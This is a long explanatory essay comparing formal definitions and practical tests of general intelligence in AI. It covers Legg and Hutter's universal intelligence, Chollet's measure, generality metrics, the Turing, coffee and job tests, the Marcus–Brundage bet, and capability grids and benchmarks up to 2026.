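- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
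- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but few people would consider 58 the more intelligent answer. If simple environments count for more, agents that make the simple guess do better on average.

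*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) treats the formula as one of a large family of measures, since any other set of non-negative weights would give a measure of the same form.

Deep Blue scores very low on Legg and Hutter's measure. Chess gets little weight because it takes a fairly long program to describe, and Deep Blue scores little in other environments. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after each observation, then picks the best one 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. This learner would be hopeless at chess, but it can learn simple patterns in almost any environment.

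The generalist does not always come out ahead, though. Suppose there are only three environments, and compare a specialist, A, with a generalist, B:

| Environment | K | Weight | A's expected reward | B's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Second | 2 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Third | 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.6 |

A's total is 0.5 + 0.05 + 0 = 0.55, and B's is 0.3 + 0.15 + 0.075 = 0.525. A scores higher, although it is nearly useless in two of the three environments, because it specialises in the simplest one. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) raises a similar objection to the full formula. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but an agent's score depends almost entirely on those with 100 bits or fewer. Universal intelligence is a weighted average of performance, so a high score does not directly indicate breadth.

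### The choice of language

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. Suppose another language reverses the K values in the example, so that the first environment has a K of 3 and the third a K of 1. A's total falls to 0.125 + 0.05 + 0 = 0.175, although A itself has not changed. B's total stays at 0.525 because B does equally well in every environment. An agent with uneven results, like A, can score very high or very low depending on the language.

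Changing the language can raise any K by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates from one language to the other. A few hundred bits make little difference to the complexity of a very long string, but in the formula for universal intelligence, ten bits can change a weight by a factor of 1,024. Legg and Hutter knew that the ranking of agents could depend on the language, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines, as long as the language was simple.

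In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how much an agent's universal intelligence can depend on the language used to describe environments. They studied AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent with the highest possible universal intelligence. AIXI considers every environment that fits what it has seen, treats simpler ones as more likely and takes the action with the best expected reward. An environment could give zero reward for ever after the first action AIXI would choose, and the maximum reward for ever after any other first action. In some languages, this environment has such a short description that it gets 99.9% of the weight in the score. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while any agent that takes a different first action scores at least 0.999.

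Leike and Hutter also proved that every computable rule of behaviour, including doing nothing, comes close to the highest possible score in some programming language. Such languages are contrived, but it is hard to state a rule that excludes them. Markus Müller tried to identify the natural ones by how easily each language can simulate the others, but the calculation has no solution. A rule could instead require short translations to and from an ordinary language, but someone would still have to choose the ordinary language. That rule might not exclude much either, because giving one environment 99.9% of the weight cuts the weight of the others to a thousandth of what it was, which adds only about ten bits to each of their programs.

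### From a definition to a test

Even if everyone agreed on a language, nobody could calculate the score, because no program can compute K in every case. If one could, a short program could use it to search through all strings in order, find the first with a complexity above a million bits, and print it. That short program would then be a description of the string far shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction. In practice, researchers can find a short program for something but usually cannot rule out an even shorter one, because some of the shorter candidates will still be running and there is no general way to tell whether they will ever finish.

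Legg and Hutter accepted this. They wrote that they were offering a definition and that finding good tests for it was a separate job. They suggested replacing K with Leonid Levin's measure, which adds the base-2 logarithm of a program's running time to its length. A 20-bit program that takes 1,024 steps then has a complexity of 30. Levin's measure can be computed because a search can abandon any candidate that has run for too long.

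*Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) describes an "anytime test" that relies on a computable measure of complexity. In the test's environments, agents of different ability must be able to get different scores, actions must have immediate consequences, and expected scores must be balanced so that it makes sense to average them. The test samples these environments and adjusts the sample to the examinee's level. An examiner can stop at any time and have an estimate, which improves the longer the test runs. The test gives complex environments more weight than Legg and Hutter's definition does, so specialising in something trivial is less of an advantage.

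The test was meant to suit people, animals and machines equally. The project's website, anYnt's *Anytime Universal Intelligence*, lists a 2011 comparison between people and Q-learning, a simple method that learns how much reward to expect from each action in each situation. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) later looked at 140 experiments from a benchmark that compared people with simple learning programs of this kind. The Q-learning programs did about as well as the people.

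Q-learning programs cannot hold a conversation or read a map, so this result probably reflects the benchmark more than the programs' abilities. Artificial environments can be fair to every kind of agent and still leave out most of what people need intelligence for.

### No free lunch

Some critics have argued that the no-free-lunch theorem makes universal intelligence impossible. According to the theorem, any two optimisation algorithms perform equally well on average across all possible problems, if all problems are equally likely.

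For example, a program has seen the binary digits 0, 0, 0 and has to predict the next one. Half of all sequences that begin this way continue with 0 and half with 1. If every sequence is equally likely, the program has a 50% chance of being right whether it predicts 0, predicts 1 or tosses a coin, because the earlier digits give it no information about the next one.

The theorem rules out a system that beats chance on average over all conceivable problems. But people don't face all conceivable problems with equal probability, because the world is full of regularities. A system that uses those regularities well can be better than another at every task anyone is likely to give it. The theorem implies that a learner has to assume something about the world and will do badly where the assumption is false. This applies to people too, so it is no reason to think that a machine could not have human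 breadth.

Legg and Hutter replied that the theorem does not apply to their formula, which does not weight environments equally. They conceded that a more general theorem might limit all computable agents, but said they knew of none.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet uses the no free lunch theorem to argue that no intelligence is universal and that generality always depends on a chosen scope of tasks. He thinks human intelligence is quite specialised. People are good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest point. They can fit shapes together in two dimensions, have more trouble in three, and are effectively helpless in four. Chollet compares this to physical fitness, which helps a person run, swim and climb mountains but would not let them survive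 on Venus.

Chollet concludes that researchers should measure AI against tasks that matter to people, whereas Legg and Hutter count it as an advantage that their formula is not specific to humans. Chollet's approach seems better for judging whether a system has roughly human breadth. Legg and Hutter's formula also requires someone to choose the programming language used to measure program length, and there is little reason to expect program length to match what anyone cares about.

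### Skill divided by priors and experience

Chollet's formula for skill-acquisition efficiency compares what a system achieves with what it had to go on:

I = average over all tasks T in the scope of [ω × θ × Σ Pr(C) × GD ÷ (P + E)]

- θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value that the evaluator places on reaching it.
- C is a curriculum, meaning a sequence of training situations with feedback, and Pr(C) is its probability. The sum runs over the curricula that bring the system up to θ, so a system that only sometimes gets there has a lower score.
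- GD is generalisation difficulty, from 0 to 1.
- P stands for priors, the share of the shortest solution that the system already contains before training.
- E stands for experience, the relevant new information that the system receives during training, as a fraction of the solution's length.

Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty, the least obvious of these, with points on a line. In training, the point −0.75 has the label "false" and 0.15 has the label "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if greater than zero", but it mislabels a new point, −0.1, whose correct label is "true". A longer program that stores the training points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right.

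Generalization difficulty (GD) measures how much must be added to the shortest program that fits the training cases to get one that also works on the test, as a fraction of the working program's length. If the training program already works on the test, GD is zero. The version that accounts for the developers also treats whatever the system contained at the start as available for building the working program. Chollet's text describes GD as the share of the solution that the training program explains, but his formula gives the share it leaves unexplained. Only the formula fits the rest of his argument.

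Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task, one after 10 examples and the other after 1,000. Let value and skill be 1 and GD be 0.5. Each system starts with a tenth of the solution, so P is 0.1. If each example adds new information worth a thousandth of the solution, E is 0.01 for the fast learner and 1 for the slow one. The fast learner scores 0.5 ÷ 0.11, or about 4.5, and the slow learner scores 0.5 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.45. The fast learner needed a hundredth of the examples but scores only ten times as high because the formula adds P to E before dividing.

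Now suppose the fast learner was fast only because its developers had built in 99% of the solution. P is then 0.99, and GD can be no more than about 0.01, because so little was left to work out. The fast learner's score drops to about 0.01, well below the slow learner's, although it would still rank higher if we counted only the examples each learner needed.

The two formulas give very different scores to a machine that looks up every answer in a gigantic table. Legg and Hutter disregard how an agent works inside, and they accept that such a machine would be highly intelligent if it did well in a wide range of environments. It would score close to zero on Chollet's formula because it had the whole solution from the beginning. Legg and Hutter also object to including computing resources in the definition. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would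 call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller.

The point about brains and computing power is fair, but Chollet's formula concerns information, and a slow learner also loses some reward under Legg and Hutter's formula. The better choice depends on what one wants to know. A company that wants to use a system for known tasks mainly needs to know how well the system does them. Something closer to Chollet's measure would be more useful for predicting how the system will handle a job that nobody has prepared it for.

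Chollet's definition is very hard to apply to an LLM. Suppose a model learns a new task from ten examples in a prompt. If the measurement starts after training, the weights are the model's priors, and someone would have to work out how much of the solution they already contain. Model size is not a substitute, because Chollet counts only relevant information. If the measurement starts with the untrained network, the relevant parts of all its training text count as experience.

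These two ways of counting can give very different results for the same model. Priors can never exceed 1, because nothing can contain more than the whole solution, but experience has no upper limit, because a fact can count again each time it comes up if the system has not yet learned it. Outsiders also rarely know what was in the training data, and every quantity except value and skill depends on finding shortest programs, which raises the problem of computing K again.

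*Towards A Measure Of General Machine Intelligence* (2021) proposed a computable "generalisation index". Chollet instead controlled priors through his choice of tasks, designing the ARC-AGI puzzles to require only basic knowledge, such as what an object is. He did not claim that his definition of intelligence was the only correct one.

### Separating generality from ability

Both formulas combine breadth and ability in a single number, whereas Hernández-Orallo and colleagues treat the two separately. In their view, a system is fully general if it can do every task up to some level of difficulty, even if that level is low.

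They start with a measure of difficulty, *h*, such as the number of things a task requires someone to remember. ψ(h) is the share of tasks at that difficulty that the system gets right. The rest follows from the curve of ψ(h):

- Capability, Ψ, is the area under the curve. This is a narrower use of the word than usual.
- M is the area under the curve of h × ψ(h). It increases as the successes move towards harder tasks.
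- Spread, S, is √(2M − Ψ²).
- Generality, Γ, is 1 ÷ S.

Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10, with equally many tasks at each level. Three systems can each get half of the tasks right and still differ a great deal in generality:

| What the system gets right | Ψ | M | S | Γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to difficulty 5, nothing above | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | infinite |
| Half of the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 25 | 5 | 0.2 |
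| Nothing up to difficulty 5, everything above | 5 | 37.5 | 7.07 | 0.14 |

A system that gets half of the tasks right at every difficulty might be a specialist that solves every task in half of the subjects and none in the others. The metric can detect this even if nobody has sorted the tasks into subjects. The variation in a system's scores from task to task is a less reliable sign of specialisation. In the paper's example, two agents both average 0.625 over six tasks. One fails every task in one of four subject areas. The other does very well on easy tasks and badly on hard ones, so its scores vary more than the first agent's.

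Empirical results also suggest that capability and generality can vary independently. The study compared 48 people with 12 computer programs on letter series such as "a, d, g, j", which continues with "m". Two programs that looked for arithmetic patterns were highly capable but less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series but missed easy ones that followed another kind of pattern. Among 496 people who solved mazes, the correlation between capability and generality was only 0.03.

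One weakness of the metric is that it depends on how researchers measure difficulty. The team analysed 419 programs that classify iris flowers, and the program ranked most general changed with the measure of difficulty. This could matter a lot for LLMs. A model that proves theorems but fails at things an eight-year-old can do has a large spread if difficulty means how hard a task is for people. The same results could look perfectly general if difficulty means how often other LLMs fail.

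The metric also covers only the tasks in the test. If the test consisted entirely of chess problems, Deep Blue could score as extremely general. A system that can do all of the very easiest tasks and nothing harder has infinite generality, so the number means little unless it is reported with capability.

### Replacing "intelligence" with generality

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that researchers should measure generality instead of intelligence. They identify three assumptions behind intelligence tests for AI: that systems should do well on a broad range of tasks (generality), that a fixed set of tasks can represent ability (stability), and that intelligence is a real property that explains good performance (realism). They want to keep only generality.

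Part of their evidence is that models rank differently on ARC-AGI, on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer, and on practical tasks such as coding. This shows that ARC-AGI is a poor guide to which chatbot people will like, but a test of unfamiliar puzzles was not meant to predict that. The case against ARC-AGI would be stronger if its scores failed to predict how well models learn other unfamiliar tasks.

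They also describe two engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The engineer who relies on stability trains a robot for handball and badminton, and it fails at polo, while the one who aims for generality trains a robot for all three sports, and it succeeds. The comparison is unfair because only the successful robot had practised polo. By Chollet's standard of developer-aware generalisation, neither engineer has shown that a robot can take up a new sport.

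The mathematics has problems too. Dhar and colleagues first define generality as average performance over a distribution of tasks. They then argue, correctly, that an average is not enough, because systems with the same average can fail in very different places. So they switch to 1 divided by spread, and cite Hernández-Orallo and colleagues for it. But their formula for spread is a different one. It measures how far a system's successes lie from their own average difficulty:

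S² = the area under the curve of (h − h̄)² × ψ(h), where h̄ is the average difficulty of the successes

By this formula, a system that does every task up to difficulty 5 has a spread of 3.2 instead of 0. One that does every task up to difficulty 10 has a spread of 9.1, so it counts as less general although it can do all the same tasks and more. A system that fails every task up to difficulty 5 but does every task from 5 to 10 has the same spread, 3.2, as the system that can do only the easy half. This plainly contradicts the stated meaning of a small spread, which is success on the easier tasks followed by a clean decline. The 2021 formula avoids both errors, so they are a reason to use that formula rather than to give up on measuring generality.

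Their last argument comes from multitask learning, in which a model trains on many tasks so that what it learns from one can help with another. They derive a bound on the error in estimating a model's average performance from a test of *n* tasks with *m* questions each. Leaving out constants, the bound is 1/√m + 1/√n. With 25 tasks and 100 questions per task, that comes to 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. They claim that the error is roughly 1/√(nm), which would be 0.02, but this does not follow from their bound. Adding questions about the same 25 tasks provides no information about tasks that are not in the test.

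The corrected version still supports testing on many tasks, and suggests that adding new tasks usually helps more than adding questions to old ones. It assumes that researchers pick tasks at random from all the tasks that matter. Nobody has a list of those, so Dhar and colleagues face the same problem of choosing and weighting tasks as everyone else.

They may be right that evaluators don't need the word "intelligence". Systems could do well on many tasks because the tasks overlap, not because of a single underlying ability, and factor analysis of real scores can help to examine that possibility. But under their account, Legg and Hutter's lookup table would be perfectly general if it were large enough. To find out whether a system can learn what nobody taught it, researchers still need to consider its priors and experience, whatever they call the result.

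## Tests and checklists proposed for general intelligence

Chollet's formula is so hard to apply to an LLM that people who argue about AGI mostly use tests that anyone can picture. Some consist of one task that supposedly requires general intelligence, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Others are checklists of many abilities. A single task has the same weakness as chess, because someone may find a narrow way to do it. A long checklist is harder to pass that way, but someone has to choose the items and decide how to combine the scores.

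Informal lists of what a generally intelligent machine should be able to do are nearly as old as AI research. According to Scientific American, Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1970 that machines would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car, tell a joke and play office politics. Chatbots can now handle Shakespeare fairly well, but they can't grease a car because they have no physical body.

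### Passing for a person

In Turing's imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. Turing predicted in 1950 that in about fifty years a machine would fool an average interrogator at least 30% of the time after five minutes of questions. People later treated this forecast as a pass mark, though *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* points out that there is no agreement on exactly what counts as success. The same explainer notes that ELIZA, a simple program that turned users' statements into questions, sometimes passed for human in the 1960s.

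Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the three-way version with students and paid online participants. Each interrogator had five minutes to talk to a person and a system at the same time. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its games when it was told to act like an introverted young person who used internet slang, and in 36% without that persona. They picked ELIZA in 23% of its games, and GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, in 21% without a persona.

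So a set of rules from the 1960s did about as well as an LLM that could translate and write code, and a paragraph of acting instructions doubled GPT-4.5's success. Neither result has much to do with breadth. Entrants for the Loebner Prize, an earlier annual contest based on Turing's game, may also have gained more from imitating human typing errors than from showing intelligence, according to *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (Ng, 2026). The game also penalises ability, because a machine that multiplies too fast reveals that it is a machine. Turing expected a good player to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic.

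The five-minute Turing test is no longer a serious hurdle. A longer one could still be informative, because an interrogator with two hours could invent a card game, teach it to both the human and the machine, and see which learns it. The interrogator's freedom to ask for anything is the best feature of Turing's design, and Ng kept it in his own test.

### Coffee, a degree and a job

The coffee test, usually attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a cup of coffee. It has to find the coffee, the water and a mug, and work out how to use a coffee maker it has never seen. In 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence reported that its robots could make espresso drinks on a professional machine, but they had practised that job. A specialised robot could do the same in any kitchen its developers had prepared it for, so the test works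 only in homes the developers have not seen.

Nobody has set how many homes a robot must visit or how often it may fail, so it is easy to claim a pass that others would struggle to dispute. Even a fair pass would mostly show breadth in housework, which in Chollet's terms is broad rather than extreme generalisation. The test is also of little use for assessing a chatbot unless someone connects it to a robot.

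Goertzel's robot student test is broader. It requires a robot to enrol at a university, take the same classes as human students and earn a degree. Written exams are the easiest part to fake because training data includes many textbooks and past papers, and today's models could probably pass the written exams for many degrees. Three or four years of laboratory work, group projects and courses that build on earlier ones would be harder to fake. The robot would have to remember in its final year what it learned in its first. However, the test takes years, and developers would have replaced the model long before graduation.

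Nils Nilsson, another pioneer of AI, proposed the employment test in 2005. Programs pass if they can do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay, and progress is measured by the share of jobs they can do acceptably. A high share doesn't prove generality, because a thousand specialised programs could raise it to 100% even if each could do only one job. Nilsson saw this problem and urged researchers to build systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs. The test works much better if one such system has to do all the jobs.

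Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes a small test of this kind, in which a researcher gave models tasks from his own work. One was to rebuild an interactive web page for a complicated economic model. Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code produced a working page, but too much of it was wrong or missing for him to use. He put the chance of an AI getting it right on the first try at 10% by the end of 2026 and 50% by late 2027. He also wrote that he could have done a lot more to help the models, so he was measuring what they did for a busy colleague, not the most they could do.

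The AI researcher Andrew Ng published his Turing-AGI test in January 2026. A judge designs a work experience lasting several days, and the candidate, a machine or a skilled professional, goes through it on a computer with a web browser and video calls. The judge might train the candidate as a call-centre operator, then give it feedback as it takes calls. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person. Nobody reveals the job in advance, because Ng thinks developers inevitably tune their models, at least indirectly, to any published set of questions.

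This is probably the best of the job tests, because it includes a period of learning and the developers don't know the job in advance. But several companies already sell AI systems for call centres, and one of those might pass Ng's own example without being able to do anything else. To rule that out, the judges would need to set the same system many unrelated jobs, and Ng does not say how many. He proposed the test as a competition, and hoped that if every system failed, the result would reduce some of the hype about AGI.

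### The Marcus–Brundage bet

On 30 December 2024, the psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of LLMs, bet Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, that AI would be able to do fewer than eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. If Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to charity; if Brundage loses, he gives $20,000. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they agree that eight out of ten would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. They left out robotics so that the bet wouldn't depend on hardware.

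| Task | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new mainstream film, including the jokes, motives and plot twists | Plausible, but unproven |
| 2. Do the same for new novels, reading beyond the literal text | Plausible, but unproven |
| 3. Write short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality with nothing made up | Unproven |
| 4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Close, on small puzzle games |
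| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Unproven |
| 6. Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description | Unproven |
| 7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human involvement | Apparently far off |
| 8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays on the same terms | Apparently far off |
| 9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre discoveries on the same terms | Arguably done in computer science |
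| 10. Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that software can check | Probably feasible |

On the day OpenAI released Astra, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. That does not quite settle where the bet stands, because the judges are to decide whether a task is technically feasible at modest cost (for example, $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort), even if nobody has tried it. The mathematical results of October and November also came after his post.

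The video-game task has the most direct evidence. According to the AGI Society, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions. A commercial game with a large three-dimensional world is a different challenge, and the task's standard of "almost any" game is demanding.

Marcus and Brundage later revised the tenth task after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about its wording. A system must now correctly convert 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, using only results that formal libraries already contain or can easily reach. In August 2026 Litt conceded a separate bet on whether AI could write a paper worthy of a prestigious journal, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*. Williams (2026) estimates in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous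 problem* that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis probably contains more Lean code than people have ever written. Getting all 20 papers right is a strict standard, but it no longer looks out of reach.

That proof is also odd evidence about bug-free code. Lean rejects any invalid step, so in one sense the proof contains no bugs. But ordinary software has no such checker, and a customer's description of what a program should do is much vaguer than a mathematical statement. Even professional programmers rarely write 10,000 lines without a bug.

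Whether anyone has met the discovery task depends on how much human involvement it allows. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the result truly amazing but notes that Alpöge guided Claude extensively over months. He argues that if AGI had arrived, the mathematician would not have been necessary. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) also reports that people still set the agenda and supply the first strategies. With that much guidance, the proof does not seem to meet the bet's condition of little or no human involvement. Marcus's inference about AGI is less convincing, because human mathematicians need collaborators too.

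The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is a better candidate. Anthropic says its model found the main algorithm without human input, and the result overturned a long-standing assumption. Computer science has no Nobel Prize, so the judges would have to decide whether the result counts as Nobel-level science.

There is little evidence on the two writing tasks, and it suggests the opposite. *Hurtling through 2026*, a set of forecasts, includes the target of producing an original text adventure from a one-paragraph prompt, with ten hours of play and as good as the admired game *Counterfeit Monkey*. It reports that two AI models, Sol and Fable, judged that this target had clearly not been met. However, the target is a game rather than a novel, and AI models may be poor judges of either.

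AI has come closest on tasks whose results someone can check, such as a solved puzzle or a valid proof. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test. Marcus also expected Astra to do best in such areas. It is harder to train AI to write a Pulitzer-calibre book because the quality of a book can't be checked in the same way.

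One reader objected under the original post that books, screenplays and discoveries of this calibre would show much more than AGI, since hardly any people can produce them. This makes the bet lopsided as a test, because a system with the full breadth of an ordinary adult would fail it. Brundage can still win if AI fails at the books and the screenplays, but only if it does all eight other tasks, including writing bug-free code.

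A system might also win without being as general as the win suggests. Marcus and Brundage rule out ten completely separate systems but allow some tailoring to each task. One LLM with ten different harnesses would probably qualify, though by Chollet's developer-aware standard, much of the adaptation would be the engineers' work.

### A grid of performance and breadth

Morris and colleagues wanted to replace a single finishing line with a set of grades. Their grid has two columns, narrow and general, and its rows compare a system's performance with that of people. Leaving out the bottom row, which is for things that are not AI, it looked like this in 2023:

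| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Watson | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammar checkers | None |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | The protein-folding program AlphaFold | None |

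A general system has to handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. To be rated at a given level, it must meet that level's standard on most of these tasks, so a "competent" general system may be brilliant at some and a beginner at others. Its performance is compared with that of people who have the relevant skill, so a model's French is judged against French speakers rather than the general population.

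The grid clarifies what a claim about AGI means, but placing Astra on it is difficult. Morris and colleagues did not list the tasks or say how many make up "most", and for most kinds of work nobody knows what the median skilled adult would score. The consultancy Forrester has still applied a similar label. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Forrester says Astra meets the definition of AGI that the firm published 13 months earlier. It advises clients to call Astra or Anthropic's Claude Fable "competent AGI" when either runs in the right harness, and treats this as the first of four stages.

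The grid also cannot show a system becoming broader, because it has only two columns. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose five degrees of generality, which run from a single task, as with AlphaGo, through groups of related tasks and wider sets of domains, to full generality. An X-ray classifier extended to CT scans and then to written reports would move up this scale but stay in the grid's narrow column. The boundaries between the degrees are a matter of judgement, because there is no standard way to count tasks or decide when two domains are different.

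### Ten abilities and an average

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, did supply a list. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of an adult with a good education. Their list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built up over a century of giving people many different tests and seeing which scores tend to go together. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities, and each of those into narrower ones. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities, adapted tests that psychologists use on people, and gave each ability 10 points out of 100:

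| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on the spot | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Because of the 10-point cap, a system that could do only mathematics would score at most 10%, however good it was. GPT-5 had full marks for mathematics in 2025, so a model that proved the Riemann hypothesis would score no higher than GPT-5 in that subject. Hendrycks and colleagues list no scores on the project's website for models later than GPT-5.

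GPT-5's total score was more than double GPT-4's, but both models scored zero for storing long-term memories, which means learning something new from experience and still having it later. A model with full marks for everything else could still score 90%, yet it would start each working day without anything it had learned on the job, which would make most jobs very hard to do.

Using a different average does not really solve this. A geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score zero, despite the obvious progress between them. If GPT-5 had earned one point for memory storage, its geometric mean would have been about 49%. It seems better to publish the ten scores separately.

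Equal weights are also hard to defend except as a convenience. Speed, which includes reaction time and moving a mouse pointer, counts as much as reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, which is reasonable, but leaving out speed and splitting reasoning into two categories would give the same models different totals.

Tests built for people may not measure the same things in machines. Psychologists have tested so many people that if someone can repeat a long list of digits backwards, they can predict quite a lot about how that person will do on other tasks. But an LLM might do well because the digits are still in its input. Similarly, software that saves old conversations and pastes them back in can make a model look as if it had learned something. The list by Hendrycks and colleagues has some protection against tuning because it describes abilities instead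 of fixed questions, so anyone can write new questions for each ability.

Google DeepMind's framework of March 2026, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, also lists ten abilities: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing what one knows), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. It proposes giving AI systems and a broad sample of adults the same unpublished tasks, then showing where the system falls among the people on each ability. The result is a profile, so a gap in memory stays visible. Learning is also measured separately, which matters to anyone who accepts Chollet's definition of intelligence. However, the framework has no results yet, and its usefulness would depend on the quality of the unpublished tasks.

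### Economic work as the standard

OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026), an article for the Chinese outlet Huxiu, separates this into three conditions: the system must cover a wide range of work, do it better than people and run with a high degree of autonomy. The definition does not require consciousness or humanlike thinking. It is much harder to meet if "work" includes nursing and plumbing, because no chatbot without a body could do most of either.

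OpenAI has not always used this standard. Tech Trenches contrasts the charter with a profit threshold in the company's reported contract with Microsoft, and with Brockman's personal judgement at the Astra launch. Press reports put the threshold at $100 billion. Profit is a poor measure of generality, since Google has earned as much mainly from search and advertising software. Until the contract was amended in April 2026, reaching AGI could allow OpenAI to stop sharing revenue with Microsoft. Less money now depends on whether a system counts as AGI.

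Two benchmarks from autumn 2025 come closer to what the charter describes. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on tasks that professionals in 44 occupations wrote based on their own work, such as producing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals compared a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 complete freelance projects, including animations, architectural plans and small games. Judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the results, and the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of them.

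GDPval and the test using freelance projects appeared about a month apart and tested models of the same generation. GDPval's tasks came with the necessary files and a clear description, and most of them called for a document. The freelance projects were longer and often required the agent to get several kinds of file right together. AI was almost level with professionals on GDPval and almost useless on the freelance projects, so conclusions about its ability to do "economically valuable work" depended on which test a person took as representative.

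Both of those results are now old. By March 2026 OpenAI was reporting 83% on GDPval for GPT-5.4. The AGI Society lists Astra's scores as 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which tests complex professional tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. 吴 describes AutomationBench as the closest of the three to real office processes, and concludes that Astra rivals or beats people when rules are clear and answers are checkable, but still fails often when a job is long and its goal is vague. That conclusion seems plausible. But the charter's standard is whether systems "outperform" people, and these percentages don't show how well people would do on the same tasks, so a score of 41.4% could be poor or excellent by comparison.

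### Whether people are the right yardstick

Nearly every proposal so far compares AI with people. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, Yann LeCun and colleagues (2026) argue that this is a mistake. They argue that evolution made people good at the things that mattered for survival, such as walking and planning, and that people seem general to themselves only because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but they write that he is not good at chess by the standard of computer programs that are fairly easy to write and play much better.

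Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say a brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems because their memory, time and attention are limited. That is true, but it is also true of any machine anyone could build. The argument shows that nothing is general in the absolute sense, but not whether one system can be much broader than another.

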